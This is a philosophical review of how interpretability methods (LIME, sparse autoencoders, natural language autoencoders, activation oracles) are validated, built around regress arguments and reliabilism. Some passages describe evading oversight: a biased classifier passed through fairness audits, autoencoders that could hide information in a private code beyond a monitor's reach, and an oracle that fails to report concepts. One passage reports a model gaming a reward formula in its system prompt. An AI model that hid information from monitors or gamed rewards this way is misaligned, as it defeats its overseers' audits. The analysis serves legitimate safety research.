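| The information plays a stated role, such as standing in for ethnicity | Interventions whose results differ between this role and its rivals, including predictions of what should *not* change |
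| Several such roles are organised in a stated way | A series of interventions on particular inputs, outputs and paths, with measurements at the steps in between |

Evidence for one claim often fails to support the next. For example, a probe can read information that a model never uses. It is also hard to infer a component's role from evidence that it is used. When neuroscientists suddenly silenced a region involved in song in zebra finches, the birds' singing broke down immediately, but it recovered after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other circuits. Similarly, when an attention head is deleted from a language model, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. The measured effect of a deletion therefore combines the head's contribution with the rest of the network's reaction.

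An experiment on mice provides an example of evidence of organisation. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might sustain this activity alone, or the two might depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the waiting period ended. It took both interventions to show that either side could keep the activity going and that the connection between them allowed one to restore the other.

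An auditor who learns that the two-input rule uses x2 may wrongly conclude that x2 predicts the target. The explanation "the model uses x2 to cancel the noise in x1" is less likely to mislead, and it can be tested. Adding the same amount to x1 and x2 leaves the output unchanged, as it should if x2 has this role.

Hu and colleagues don't present these distinctions as a fixed sequence, and a study may address only some of them. They also warn that every claim depends on how researchers measure. For example, results from swapping activations can vary with how researchers corrupt the input and which score they use. Hu and colleagues don't say how much evidence each claim needs, so their scheme is more useful for identifying overstated claims than for confirming that a finding is correct.

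### Whether an explanation must be wholly true

An explanation short enough to understand will leave out or distort some of what the model does. Oh recounts a dilemma from Beisbart and Räz, in which a completely accurate explanation of a complex model would be as hard to follow as the model itself, and a simplified one has to be partly false. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin similarly argues that if a simpler model used to explain another were perfectly faithful to it, nobody would need the original. Oh also cites mathematical results showing that, for most non-trivial models, finding an explanation that is both interpretable and faithful is computationally intractable. So even where a short and accurate explanation exists, there may be no practical way to find it.

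Critics infer that such explanations are mere rationalisations. Fleisher responds to this charge using LIME as his example. LIME's weighted sum, fitted mainly to variants close to one input, works nothing like a neural network and sometimes gives a different answer from the network it is meant to explain. Fleisher grants both points but argues that the sum can still provide significant understanding, because scientists learn a great deal from models that are false in the same ways. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they didn't interact, but it helps people understand why pressure rises with temperature.

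Fleisher looks for three signs that a falsehood is a useful idealisation: it makes the model simple enough to understand, it marks some features as irrelevant by setting their influence to zero, and it directs attention to one causal pattern among many. LIME shows all three. When LIME greys out the animal in a photograph and leaves the snow visible, a developer can see that the classifier relies on the background.

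This answers the claim that no false explanation can give understanding. It doesn't show which false explanations do, because a heat map that greyed out the wrong part of the picture would be just as simple and would direct attention just as firmly. Fleisher accepts that the signs are only evidence, and that they count only when the explanation also predicts well. He also concedes that explanation methods often disagree and may not be well supported in many of their current uses.

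Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, looks for a stricter test and borrows from the philosopher Michael Strevens the principle that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. The gas law is false, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions it ignores make almost no difference. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled nitrogen pollution and, to save computation, treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This changed the result by putting too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later dropped the assumption.

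Sullivan offers three ways to test whether an explanation is correct. The first requires the explanation, run as a model, to give the same output as the original on every input. The second, elimination, requires the original model's decision to stay the same when the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant are removed. The third only requires either condition to hold with a probability above some threshold. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the original model about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. She doubts that even 80% is enough when people want the actual reason for a decision, though it might be enough for debugging.

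Agreement on outputs isn't enough either. Slack and colleagues got a racist classifier through fairness audits, showing that an explanation can agree with a model on most inputs and still hide the feature that decides the important cases. Sullivan concludes that an explanation may need to pass both the matching and the elimination test, and that LIME and SHAP fall short. But she knew of no experiment that had run the elimination test, so on that test her conclusion rests on evidence that small changes and deliberate manipulation can mislead these methods.

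Fleisher and Sullivan disagree about what an idealisation may leave out. One of Fleisher's examples is a model of why vampire bats share food. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect how traits spread, but biologists ignore them so that the long-term benefit of sharing stands out. Strevens's principle, read strictly, would forbid this. LIME similarly ignores large changes to an applicant's finances. Fleisher thinks this focus is helpful because applicants can make small changes more easily. But it could badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a feature ever decides a case.

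Oh answers the dilemma with bounded factivity, meaning truth within limits that the explanation openly acknowledges. Users should know where an explanation departs from the truth, and its claims should lead to testable predictions. His example is a study of pancreas tissue by Klein and colleagues. Their best model for detecting type 2 diabetes relied more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures than on the beta cells that researchers usually emphasise. Guided by heat maps and similar tools, the team also measured the distance between fat cells and the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells, and found it significantly shorter in people with diabetes after controlling for age, sex and body mass index.

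The finding about fat cells depends on the tissue measurements and would hold even if the heat maps had misrepresented the model. The study therefore supports using explanations as a source of hypotheses, as Zednik and Boelsen also recommend, more than it supports the accuracy of the explanations. Oh admits that he hasn't turned bounded factivity into measurable criteria or said what bounds would be sufficient.

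### What would make a simplification harmless

The gas law, the bat model and the nitrogen model all leave things out, so the difference must be in how the omissions affect the answer to the question people are asking. A simplification is harmless if, across a stated range of cases, putting the missing detail back wouldn't change that answer. By this standard, the bat model can be a good account of how sharing benefits bats but a poor one of how fast the trait spreads. People relying on the answer also need to know the range. Sullivan notes that users of the gas law generally know enough physics to see where it idealises, whereas many people who receive explanations of AI decisions know little about machine learning.

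Someone must then establish that the omissions don't matter. Physicists can add terms for molecular interaction to the gas law and see that they shrink to almost nothing at low pressure. Knoks and Raleigh argue that this is harder for explanations of networks. Scientists who build a simplified model choose what to leave out, so they have some idea of how much it matters, but nobody understands how a network reaches its output well enough to say what an explanation has omitted. Oh is more hopeful, because researchers can inspect and test a network in ways that they can't with a human expert's intuition. Both have a point, since researchers can test an omission on any input they choose, but there are usually too many possible inputs to test them all, as Kästner and Crook note. So the claim that an omission is harmless across a range of inputs is usually an inference from a sample.

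The two-input rule shows that even a test on a single case involves a choice. Suppose the model flags a case when x1 − x2 exceeds 1.5, and an explanation treats x2 as irrelevant because it is uncorrelated with the target. The elimination test requires replacing x2 with another value, and its average, 0, is a natural choice. With a signal of 2 and noise of 3, the replacement raises the output from 2 to 5 and the model still flags the case, so the omission looks harmless. With a signal of −1 and the same noise, it raises the output from −1 to 2, and the model flags a case it had not flagged.

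When the signal and noise are both 1, the result depends on what replaces x2. Setting x2 to 0 moves the output from 1 to 2 and flips the decision. Setting it to 1, the best estimate of x2 from x1, changes neither. The elimination test doesn't determine which replacement to use, so whoever runs it needs another reason to choose one.

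## The regress argument

Whoever runs the elimination test has to choose a replacement value and needs a reason for the choice, which may itself be open to doubt. Every check on an interpretability method raises this difficulty, because whatever we use to check the method seems to need checking too. Philosophers call such a sequence a regress. In interpretability it leads to an argument that nobody can be justified in believing the output of an opaque model, meaning one whose workings people can't follow:

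1. To believe a model's output, a person needs an explanation of how the model produced it.
2. If the model is opaque, the explanation has to come from an interpretability method.
3. To believe the explanation, the person needs a reason to believe the method.
4. That reason must be of the same kind, namely an explanation of how the method produced its finding.
5. Whatever supplies the reason is another procedure, which needs a reason behind it in turn.
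6. Support can't run in a circle.
7. A chain of reasons that nobody can complete supports nothing.

Therefore nobody can be justified in believing the output of an opaque model.

Krishnan would reject premise 1, because a record of accurate outputs may be enough for justified trust. Rejecting it defeats the conclusion about outputs. But an auditor who asks whether a lending model uses postcode wants the explanation itself. For the auditor, the argument starts at premise 3, and its conclusion is that nobody can be justified in believing an interpretability method's findings. A record of accurate outputs doesn't help, because it doesn't show whether the explanation is right.

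### Three versions of the regress

People can ask why a method works, why they should believe it, or why they should believe its test score. Each question can start a regress, but the three regresses aren't equally damaging.

The explanatory regress is the least worrying. Suppose a method indicates that a language model represented "rabbit" before writing the rhyme. Someone asks how the method got this from a list of numbers, then asks for an explanation of the answer, and so on. These questions may never end, but an explanation can be good even if it relies on something that nobody has explained. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they had good reason to, because their patients felt better.

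The justificatory regress is more serious because a doubt about the method carries over to everything people infer from it. Ancient sceptics noticed that a chain of reasons must go on for ever, return to a reason already given, or stop at something with no reason behind it. This trilemma is named after the philosopher Agrippa. Premise 5 rules out stopping, premise 6 rules out returning, and premise 7 rules out going on for ever.

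The metric regress affects people who score a method instead of explaining it. They drop premise 4 but still face premise 5. A faithfulness score is useful only if high scores go with faithful explanations. To show that they do, researchers need another way to recognise faithful explanations, and if they had a dependable one, they could have used it in the first place. This is probably the version of the regress that interpretability researchers meet most often, and it is easy to overlook because a score looks like an outcome.

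### Durán's two objections to transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021) give an influential statement of the regress in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*. They imagine an algorithm A that classifies skin lesions and an "interpretable predictor" P, a second algorithm that shows which variables and relations inside A led to the result. P might relate the size, shape and colour of a mole to the output "melanoma". A supporter of transparency believes that P shows how A works, but Durán and Jongsma argue that the supporter has only "a very appealing visual output", such as a heat map, to justify this belief. P might have ignored variables that matter or grouped things in a biased way. To rule this out, someone would have to make P transparent too, which moves the problem from A to P. They think the same thing happens when auditors examine an algorithm's functions at a higher level instead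 of reading its code.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) opposes the view that a person is justified in believing an output if somebody has shown the path through the algorithm that led to it and the person has reasons or evidence to believe that this was the path. The regress begins because a heat map offers a path but no evidence that it is the right one. In his lecture slides, *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, Durán draws the regress as a ladder. One interpretable predictor is used to justify trust in A, another is used to justify trust in the first, and so on without end unless some predictor is transparent by itself. He calls the result epistemic paralysis, since no belief on the ladder is ever established.

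Durán and Jongsma's claim that P is as opaque as A "for all S knows", where S is the supporter, conflates two worries, whether we can understand the explanation method and whether its results match the network. Anyone with some statistics can follow how LIME fits its weighted sum and can read the result, so LIME isn't opaque in the way that a neural network is. We may still doubt that the sum matches the network, and making LIME easier to read wouldn't remove the doubt. But we can compare the sum's predictions with the network's outputs on new variants of the input, which requires no further explanation method. Premise 5 therefore looks too strong for claims about how outputs vary with inputs. It is more plausible for claims about what happens inside the network, which we can't check so directly.

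Durán considers a similar way to stop the regress at the bottom of the ladder, which he calls level-0 transparency. The explainer might be readable without help, or people might use a model so simple that it needs no explainer, as Rudin recommends. Durán's other objection to these cases is that if the algorithm's own workings supply the evidence for its output, the algorithm serves as its own justification, and nothing outside it could expose a mistake. He calls this self-justification in the slides and bootstrapping in the abstract of the paper "Against epistemic transparency of algorithms", which he reproduces in *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos*.

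Suppose a driver doesn't know whether her petrol gauge works. It reads "full", so she concludes that the tank is full. She then counts this as a success, because the gauge read "full" when the tank was full. After ten such successes she declares the gauge reliable, although she has never looked in the tank. Bootstrapping in this sense is always possible, but it is never informative because a broken gauge would pass the same test.

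Durán's own illustration is a pair of heat maps that Rudin published. One shows the evidence that a picture contains a Siberian husky, and the other the evidence that it contains a transverse flute. Durán infers that neither map has priority. The example is a good reason to distrust such heat maps, but it isn't a case of bootstrapping, because Rudin requested a map for a label she knew to be absurd and so had a check from outside the method.

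In the abstract, Durán traces both objections to what he calls transparency's "time-sliced, 'outsourced' inferentialist epistemology". Transparency is meant to justify a belief by inference from evidence that someone has at one moment and that another algorithm produced. This leaves out the process that produced the belief and how often that process has been right before, both of which his alternative, computational reliabilism, takes into account. But epistemologists originally raised the bootstrapping objection against reliabilism. If a reliable gauge can justify a driver's belief without her knowing that it is reliable, she seems free to use the gauge's own readings to certify that it is reliable.

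Defenders of transparency can also add information from outside the algorithm. Zednik holds that making a system transparent requires knowing which patterns in the environment the system tracks. Durán replies that if such information provides most of the justification, defenders have conceded that justification comes mainly from outside the algorithm, and if it doesn't, they need to argue why it remains secondary. This is a problem for someone who wants the justification to come from inside the algorithm, but someone who only wants to know whether a method works can accept evidence from either source.

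Reliabilism may also be less hostile to explanation methods than Durán and Jongsma suggest. *Transparent AI*, a reply subtitled "reliabilist and proud", welcomes their approach to trust but objects to their overall account. If a diagnostic algorithm can earn trust without anyone knowing how it works, an interpretable predictor should earn it in the same way. Its opacity would no longer be an objection, though someone would still have to measure how often it is right.

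### The experimenters' regress

Scientists had a similar problem long before neural networks. In the late 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars had picked up gravitational waves, but other groups built detectors and found nothing. The sociologist Harry Collins studied the dispute and described what he called the experimenters' regress in *Changing Order* (1985). To know whether a detector is good, physicists need to know whether it gives the right result. The right result depends on whether there are waves strong enough to detect, and to find that out, they need a good detector. Collins concluded that the experiments couldn't settle the dispute by themselves, and that judgements about matters such as the experimenters' competence helped to settle it.

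Interpretability has the same structure. We call a method good if it finds what the model is really doing, but we need a good method to find out what that is. Lan and colleagues describe contradictory accounts of one mechanism that researchers published in 2023 and 2024. Supporters of each account had a reason to think the other team's method was flawed.

Unlike Durán's regress, Collins's doesn't depend on opaque tools. The physicists knew how an aluminium bar worked, so their problem would have remained even if every instrument had been perfectly transparent. This suggests that the root problem is that nobody has independent access to the right answer, rather than the opacity of explanation tools, which Durán and Jongsma emphasise. Critics of Collins replied that physicists can calibrate a detector with an artificial signal of known strength, much as researchers can test an interpretability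 method on a model with a planted mechanism.

### Language models that explain language models

The claim that the explainer is as opaque as the model is an exaggeration for heat maps, but it is literally true of the newest tools, in which one language model describes another's activations in words.

An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the technique in *Activation Oracles* (2025), and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how it works. Researchers copy the target model and retrain the copy slightly. The copy's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholders, one for each word or word fragment that the target model read, and the researchers insert the target's activations at the placeholders. They train the copy on activations whose content they already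 know, such as those from a chat in which the user asked for a paradox about quantum mechanics. This is a limitation, because an auditor will want to ask about activations whose content nobody knows.

A natural language autoencoder avoids the need for labelled examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the copy of the target model that writes the descriptions the verbalizer, and the copy that turns them back into activations the reconstructor. The verbalizer's prompt has the activation in place of a word, and the reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one that the activation came from. Training has two stages:

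- In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads many passages and writes what a language model reading them might be "thinking about". The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. Without this stage the verbalizer's output is nonsense, since it has never received an activation in place of a word.
- In the second stage there are no summaries. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that the reconstructor turns into a closer match. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions.

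The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start reached 0.3 to 0.4 for Anthropic's models, and full training reached 0.6 to 0.8. The second stage doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became gibberish while the score went up.

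Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer a black box. They can't tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and the verbalizer might draw inferences that go beyond what the activation contains. They therefore needed another way to check its descriptions, and the resulting chain of checks looks a lot like Durán's ladder. The reconstructor, another language model, scores each description. To test whether the scores correlate with the truth of the descriptions, they had a third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split descriptions into separate claims and compare each claim with the passage the target model had read. They report that this judge was generally reliable but made some mistakes.

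The regress does end, though, when a person can check a claim directly, such as by reading a passage to see whether it mentions a particular king. For another of their automated graders, which looked for signs that Claude suspected a test, two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with it 97% of the time. But this only showed that the grader could recognise a description that mentioned testing. Reading the descriptions could not settle whether the model suspected a test.

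### Invented content and how people catch it

The descriptions contain a lot of invented detail. When given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 experiment by researchers in the MATS training programme, reports that about 64% of that verbalizer's claims about themes fitted the text, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details.

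Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that might separate true claims from false ones. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more often true. Deleting a true claim from a description also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was noisy, so they regard the reconstructor as only a weak check on single claims. These results cover claims about the passage. Nobody knows whether claims about the model's reasoning, which auditors care about most, have the same error rate.

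The MATS researchers tested the reconstruction score more severely. They trained two autoencoders on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the summaries used for the warm start. Claude wrote its usual guesses for one autoencoder, and the researchers told it to make every statement false for the other. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims each autoencoder made about 1,000 new passages.

| Warm start | Score before second stage | Score after | Claims that fit the text, before | After |
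|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended with nearly the same score, although one was about ten times as likely as the other to make a claim that fitted the text. In the ordinary case, the score rose while accuracy fell. The score still has some use, because training removed irrelevant material. When the researchers ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 of the 780 training steps. It took up space and couldn't help the reconstructor because it was the same for every activation, but a false detail that varies with the passage can help.

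Much of the score may come from a small part of each description. Even when Claude was inventing things, it nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly. An autoencoder that the researchers trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67. The researchers used one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training data, and even their best autoencoder was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. Their percentages probably don't apply to large models, but their warning about the score might, since the Opus 4.6 autoencoder made more accurate claims despite its lower score of 0.61.

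*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested whether the reconstruction depends on individual claims by altering 1,517 claims from a published autoencoder, one at a time, and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. A description can pass the reconstruction test by conveying only the gist of the passage. It can also pass with a private code, in which false wording helps the reconstructor because it and the verbalizer learned during training to use that wording in the same way. An evaluator that never trained with the verbalizer exposes such a code because it has not learned the wording's special meaning.

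Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of codes in their own autoencoders, since rewording the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the score. That test would catch a code that depended on exact wording, but it could miss one that depended on false details, because a description that names the wrong Korean chronicle still names the wrong one after translation.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* offers a reason why false claims might lower the score so little. Two descriptions that differ in one claim are nearly the same text, so a reconstructor that responds smoothly to text will return nearly the same activation for both, whichever is true. This is a conjecture, and its strongest form is probably false, because in some settings true claims would also help reconstruction most. But it fits the experiments, and it would explain why a monitor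 could match descriptions to activations so much better than it could spot a false claim in a description.

Activation oracles have similar problems, and their answers also depend on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by 10%, and that an oracle could build a false answer around whatever the question suggested. When they asked one about a request to bypass electronic locks, it gave a made-up rationale about memorable brand names. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* also describes a retrained oracle that fails to report concepts present in the activations, so an auditor can't treat the absence of a report as evidence that a model is clean.

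An oracle's correct answer may not come from the activations either, in which case it isn't evidence about what is inside the model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that a describer could do well on existing benchmarks without any access to the target model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues saw something similar in an informal test. A model described the film *Her* and got three of fourteen details wrong. An oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of them correctly, but asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well, so they dropped the experiment.

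Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tried to reduce the errors by separating reading from answering. One model reconstructs the original text from the activation, and another answers questions using only that reconstruction. People can inspect the reconstruction to help find where an error came from. For example, if the original says that Carl Reiner hosted an awards ceremony in 2002 and the reconstruction names a different host, the error came from the reading. The method scored 0.625 for recovering the gist, against 0.454 for the strongest earlier method, and it invented patients' names far less often on clinical summaries.

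Part of this result is close to circular. The same model, Qwen3-32B, supplied rewards during training and graded the main results, so the method may have learned to produce text that this grader scores highly. The output of the configuration that scored 0.625 suggests this. Repeated short phrases made up at least half of the text in more than a third of its reconstructions, compared with 1.5% of reconstructions before the reward training. Zhao and colleagues' results on the clinical cases are better evidence than the main scores, because a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded them and a simple rule for matching names and numbers supplied part of the reward.

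Reliable confidence estimates would help auditors tell when a tool is guessing. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence. They used models that had learned a secret word which never appeared in their outputs, and took 6,000 samples for each combination of oracle and estimate. The best method was to list the possible answers and have the oracle score each one. It was more accurate than the others for all four oracles, and its confidence scores better separated right answers from wrong ones. But an auditor can use this method only when the possible answers are few and known in advance, which excludes hidden behaviours that nobody has thought of.

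Researchers can bypass the language-model judges by intervening on the target model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that interpretability researchers have mostly verified explanations by changing an internal state and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized, then converted the edit into a change in the activations. The model gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change. Anyone can check whether a number is odd, so the regress ends there. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not reappear in the public version of the model.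 The experiment also supports only the claim about the reward, not the rest of the descriptions.

### Ways out

There are four main replies to the argument, each of which denies a different premise.

| Way out | Premise denied | What the reply puts in its place |
|---|---|---|
| A record of success | 4 | A method can earn belief by being right often, even if nobody can explain why it works |
| Cases with known answers | 5 | Somebody can know the answer without another method, for example because they built the mechanism |
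| Mutual support | 6 | Methods with different weaknesses can support one another |
| Gradual improvement | 7 | An unfinished chain can justify some confidence, and later work can correct its mistakes |

The argument can also fail at an earlier premise. Computational reliabilists reject premise 1 when the question is whether to believe the model's output, and premise 2 does not apply to people who use models simple enough to read.

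A method's record of success depends partly on cases with known answers, because somebody has to recognise the successes. If that takes another doubtful method, the metric regress returns. Patients could tell whether aspirin had relieved their headaches, but interpretability researchers mostly have to find or construct cases where the answer is available. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with English essays by people with nine different native languages. The researchers know each writer's native language, which a model might well infer to predict the next word but is unlikely to mention. A method that passes such a test still has to work on harder questions. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought* looked for the steps of a model's silent reasoning in mathematics and concluded that published autoencoders could "possibly, but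 definitely not reliably" reveal them.

How much two methods support each other depends on how independent they are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features generally supported their descriptions. This is somewhat reassuring, but sparse autoencoders and the tool that produced the descriptions both learn by reconstructing activations from the same kind of model, so they could miss the same things.

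Gradual improvement seems closest to what researchers already do. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The idea that the user was really a Russian speaker kept appearing in descriptions of the model's activations, well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply mistakenly left untranslated. They searched the training data and found such examples. The descriptions still contained many invented details, but the researchers had learned to trust recurring themes, and finding the faulty examples gave them some reason to keep doing so.

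## Trusting a method on its record, without explaining why it works

Anthropic's researchers came to trust recurring themes in their tool's descriptions because such themes were more often right, although they couldn't explain how the tool arrived at them. Doctors trusted aspirin for a similar reason: it worked, even though they couldn't explain how. Philosophers who defend reliabilism think a method can deserve belief because it is usually right, whether or not anybody can explain it.

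### Justified beliefs without reasons

The best-known version of this idea is process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He observed that ways of forming beliefs that people consider poor, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often produce errors, while those they consider good, such as perception, memory and careful reasoning, mostly produce true beliefs. He concluded that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Justification therefore comes in degrees. Someone who saw a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpsed it far away, because beliefs formed from a close look are true more often.

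The believer doesn't have to know any of this. People remember facts they learned from excellent sources long after forgetting the sources. They couldn't defend these beliefs if challenged, but Goldman counts the beliefs as justified because they have the right history.

Good reasoning from false premises can still give false conclusions, so Goldman adds a condition for beliefs inferred from other beliefs. The reasoning must usually lead from true beliefs to true beliefs, and the beliefs it starts from must be justified too. Tracing a belief back this way eventually leads to processes such as perception, which don't start from beliefs. The chain ends there because these processes must be reliable, but nobody has to show that they are.

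Goldman's theory therefore rejects premise 3 of the regress argument, that a person needs a reason to believe the method. An auditor who uses a method to conclude that a lending model uses postcode is justified in believing this if the method is reliable for such findings, even if she knows nothing about the method. In a guide to the literature on reliabilism, Olsson similarly says that the regress arises for knowledge only if knowing something requires a justified belief in it, which reliabilists about knowledge don't assume.

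The drawback is that the auditor can't tell whether her method is reliable. Another auditor might hold the same belief for the same apparent reasons but use a worthless method. On Goldman's theory only one of them is justified, and neither can use the theory to find out which.

### Durán's reliability indicators

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted Goldman's reliabilism to computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. Under their computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. But they thought Goldman's version couldn't explain why scientists put effort into checking their tools. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start by placing residents at random, so scientists need to check its random number generator. If the generator is faulty, the results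 are untrustworthy however good the rest of the simulation is.

They therefore allow a researcher to rely on a simulation without following how it reached its result, but require her to give reasons for thinking that a procedure for checking simulations is reliable. In the unpublished manuscript *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán writes that process reliabilism starts by assuming that the method is reliable, whereas computational reliabilism has to find out whether it is.

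The 2018 paper lists four sources of evidence: verification and validation (checking the program against its equations and its results against observation), robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek regard expert knowledge as weak on its own. Durán later sorted such evidence, which he calls reliability indicators, into three groups. The last column below shows how these groups apply to interpretability.

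| Group | What it covers | Evidence for an interpretability method |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, handling of data, behaviour when conditions change | How often its findings are right where the answer is known, and how often it reports something that isn't there |
| Scientific practice | Use of established concepts, theories and expertise | Independent support for what the method assumes about networks, and a clear meaning for its findings |
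| Social construction of reliability | Debate, testing and replication in wider communities | Outside teams that repeat the results, critics who try to break the method, published corrections |

The evidence that sparse autoencoders are reliable is mixed. On technical performance, they often reconstruct activations well, but a feature found in chat text may not carry over to web text. Established science supports them only partly, because they assume that activations combine a few meaningful features, and researchers still argue about how networks share concepts among neurons. They have had plenty of public scrutiny, much of it unfavourable. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2026 restatement of computational reliabilism, describes this third group as practices that keep reliability open to challenge, audit and correction, so a lack of critics does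 not count in a method's favour.

Durán thinks that no group is sufficient. His main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 ID photographs to separate people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted from everyone else. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. (The score measures how well the network ranks one group above the other, though Durán reads it as about 95% of faces classified correctly.) When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably believe that a man is a criminal because of his face, since the network used nothing that psychologists, sociologists and lawyers know about crime.

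Few people would disagree with the verdict, but it is awkward for a reliabilist. If the network were right 95% of the time about the people it was used on, the resulting beliefs would seem to be justified under Goldman's theory. Perhaps the missing theory is a sign that the accuracy wouldn't last, in which case the second group is indirect evidence of how often a method is right. Or perhaps having a theory is a separate requirement, and justification needs more than reliability. Durán wonders whether the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photographs, so he might accept the first reading, which also suits interpretability. If a probe for deception scored 0.95 on labelled sentences, we'd still want to know whether it detects deception or the subjects that liars in the test set happened to talk about.

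### How far this stops the regress

Durán and Formanek accept that a researcher who vouches for a method needs a reason, but they deny premise 4, that the reason must be an explanation of how the method works. Denying it helps, because if a tool finds a flaw that somebody deliberately put into a model, that is some reason to trust the tool even if nobody can explain how it works.

However, they keep something close to premise 5. Each source of evidence for reliability must itself be reliable, which creates a "retrospective reliability chain", and they say in a footnote that they can't answer where this chain ends. So when Durán and Jongsma (2021) write in *Response to our reviewers* that computational reliabilism doesn't inherit transparency's regress, they are right about a ladder of opaque explainers but not about chains of support in general.

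The lack of a final justification does little harm where a method's results can be checked against observed outcomes. For claims about a model's hidden reasoning, the metric regress returns, because judging whether a method is reliable still depends on the kind of evidence in dispute. Indicators from the other groups don't remove this dependence, because a community can agree for years on a method that is wrong. The regress does end for a mechanism that somebody built, since the builder knows about it from memory and written records, which everyone in the dispute already trusts.

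### Vogel's petrol gauge

The example of the driver who checks her petrol gauge against its own readings comes from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, who used it to argue against reliabilism in 2000. If the gauge works, then her eyesight, the gauge and the inferences she draws from them are all reliable. So reliabilism apparently implies that she knows the gauge is reliable, even though she never tested it.

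In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum explains that her procedure is flawed because she knows before she starts that no reading can count against the gauge. He calls this a no-lose investigation, one that the investigator knows in advance would support a claim if it were true but could never undermine it if it were false. In his illustration, a king wants to check a rumour that a jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he is, and to invent convincing ones if he isn't. Even if all the stories the king then hears are true, he has no better reason to believe the rumour than before. Measuring the petrol with a dipstick is a proper test because the result could contradict the gauge.

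Reliabilists reply that other theories share this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008, revised 2021), it affects any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think the source reliable. James van Cleve has argued that theories without this feature lead to wide-ranging scepticism. A reliabilist could therefore let people trust their eyes without prior proof and still rule out no-lose investigations. Whether that rule can fit the rest of the theory is unsettled, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* finds no completely satisfactory solution.

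Interpretability researchers can apply Titelbaum's test by asking, before they validate a method, which result would count against it. The answer depends on the claim being tested. The MATS researchers' autoencoder that started from false summaries got almost the same reconstruction score as the one that started from ordinary summaries. The score was a fair test of whether the descriptions carried much information, because a low score would have shown that they carried little. But as a test of whether the descriptions were true, it was close to a no-lose investigation.

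Durán and Formanek require researchers to give reasons, which offers some protection here, but it stops the driver only if the gauge's own readings don't count as reasons.

### The commentaries on Durán and Jongsma

Several philosophers and ethicists published replies when Durán and Jongsma recommended computational reliabilism for medical AI. In *Transparent AI*, Abhishek Mishra objected that they had conflated different types of opacity. In the usual machine learning account, a network is opaque because training optimises a very large number of quantities at once, while people reason on a smaller scale and in terms that mean something to them. Mishra finds it unclear why explanation methods couldn't overcome this type of opacity.

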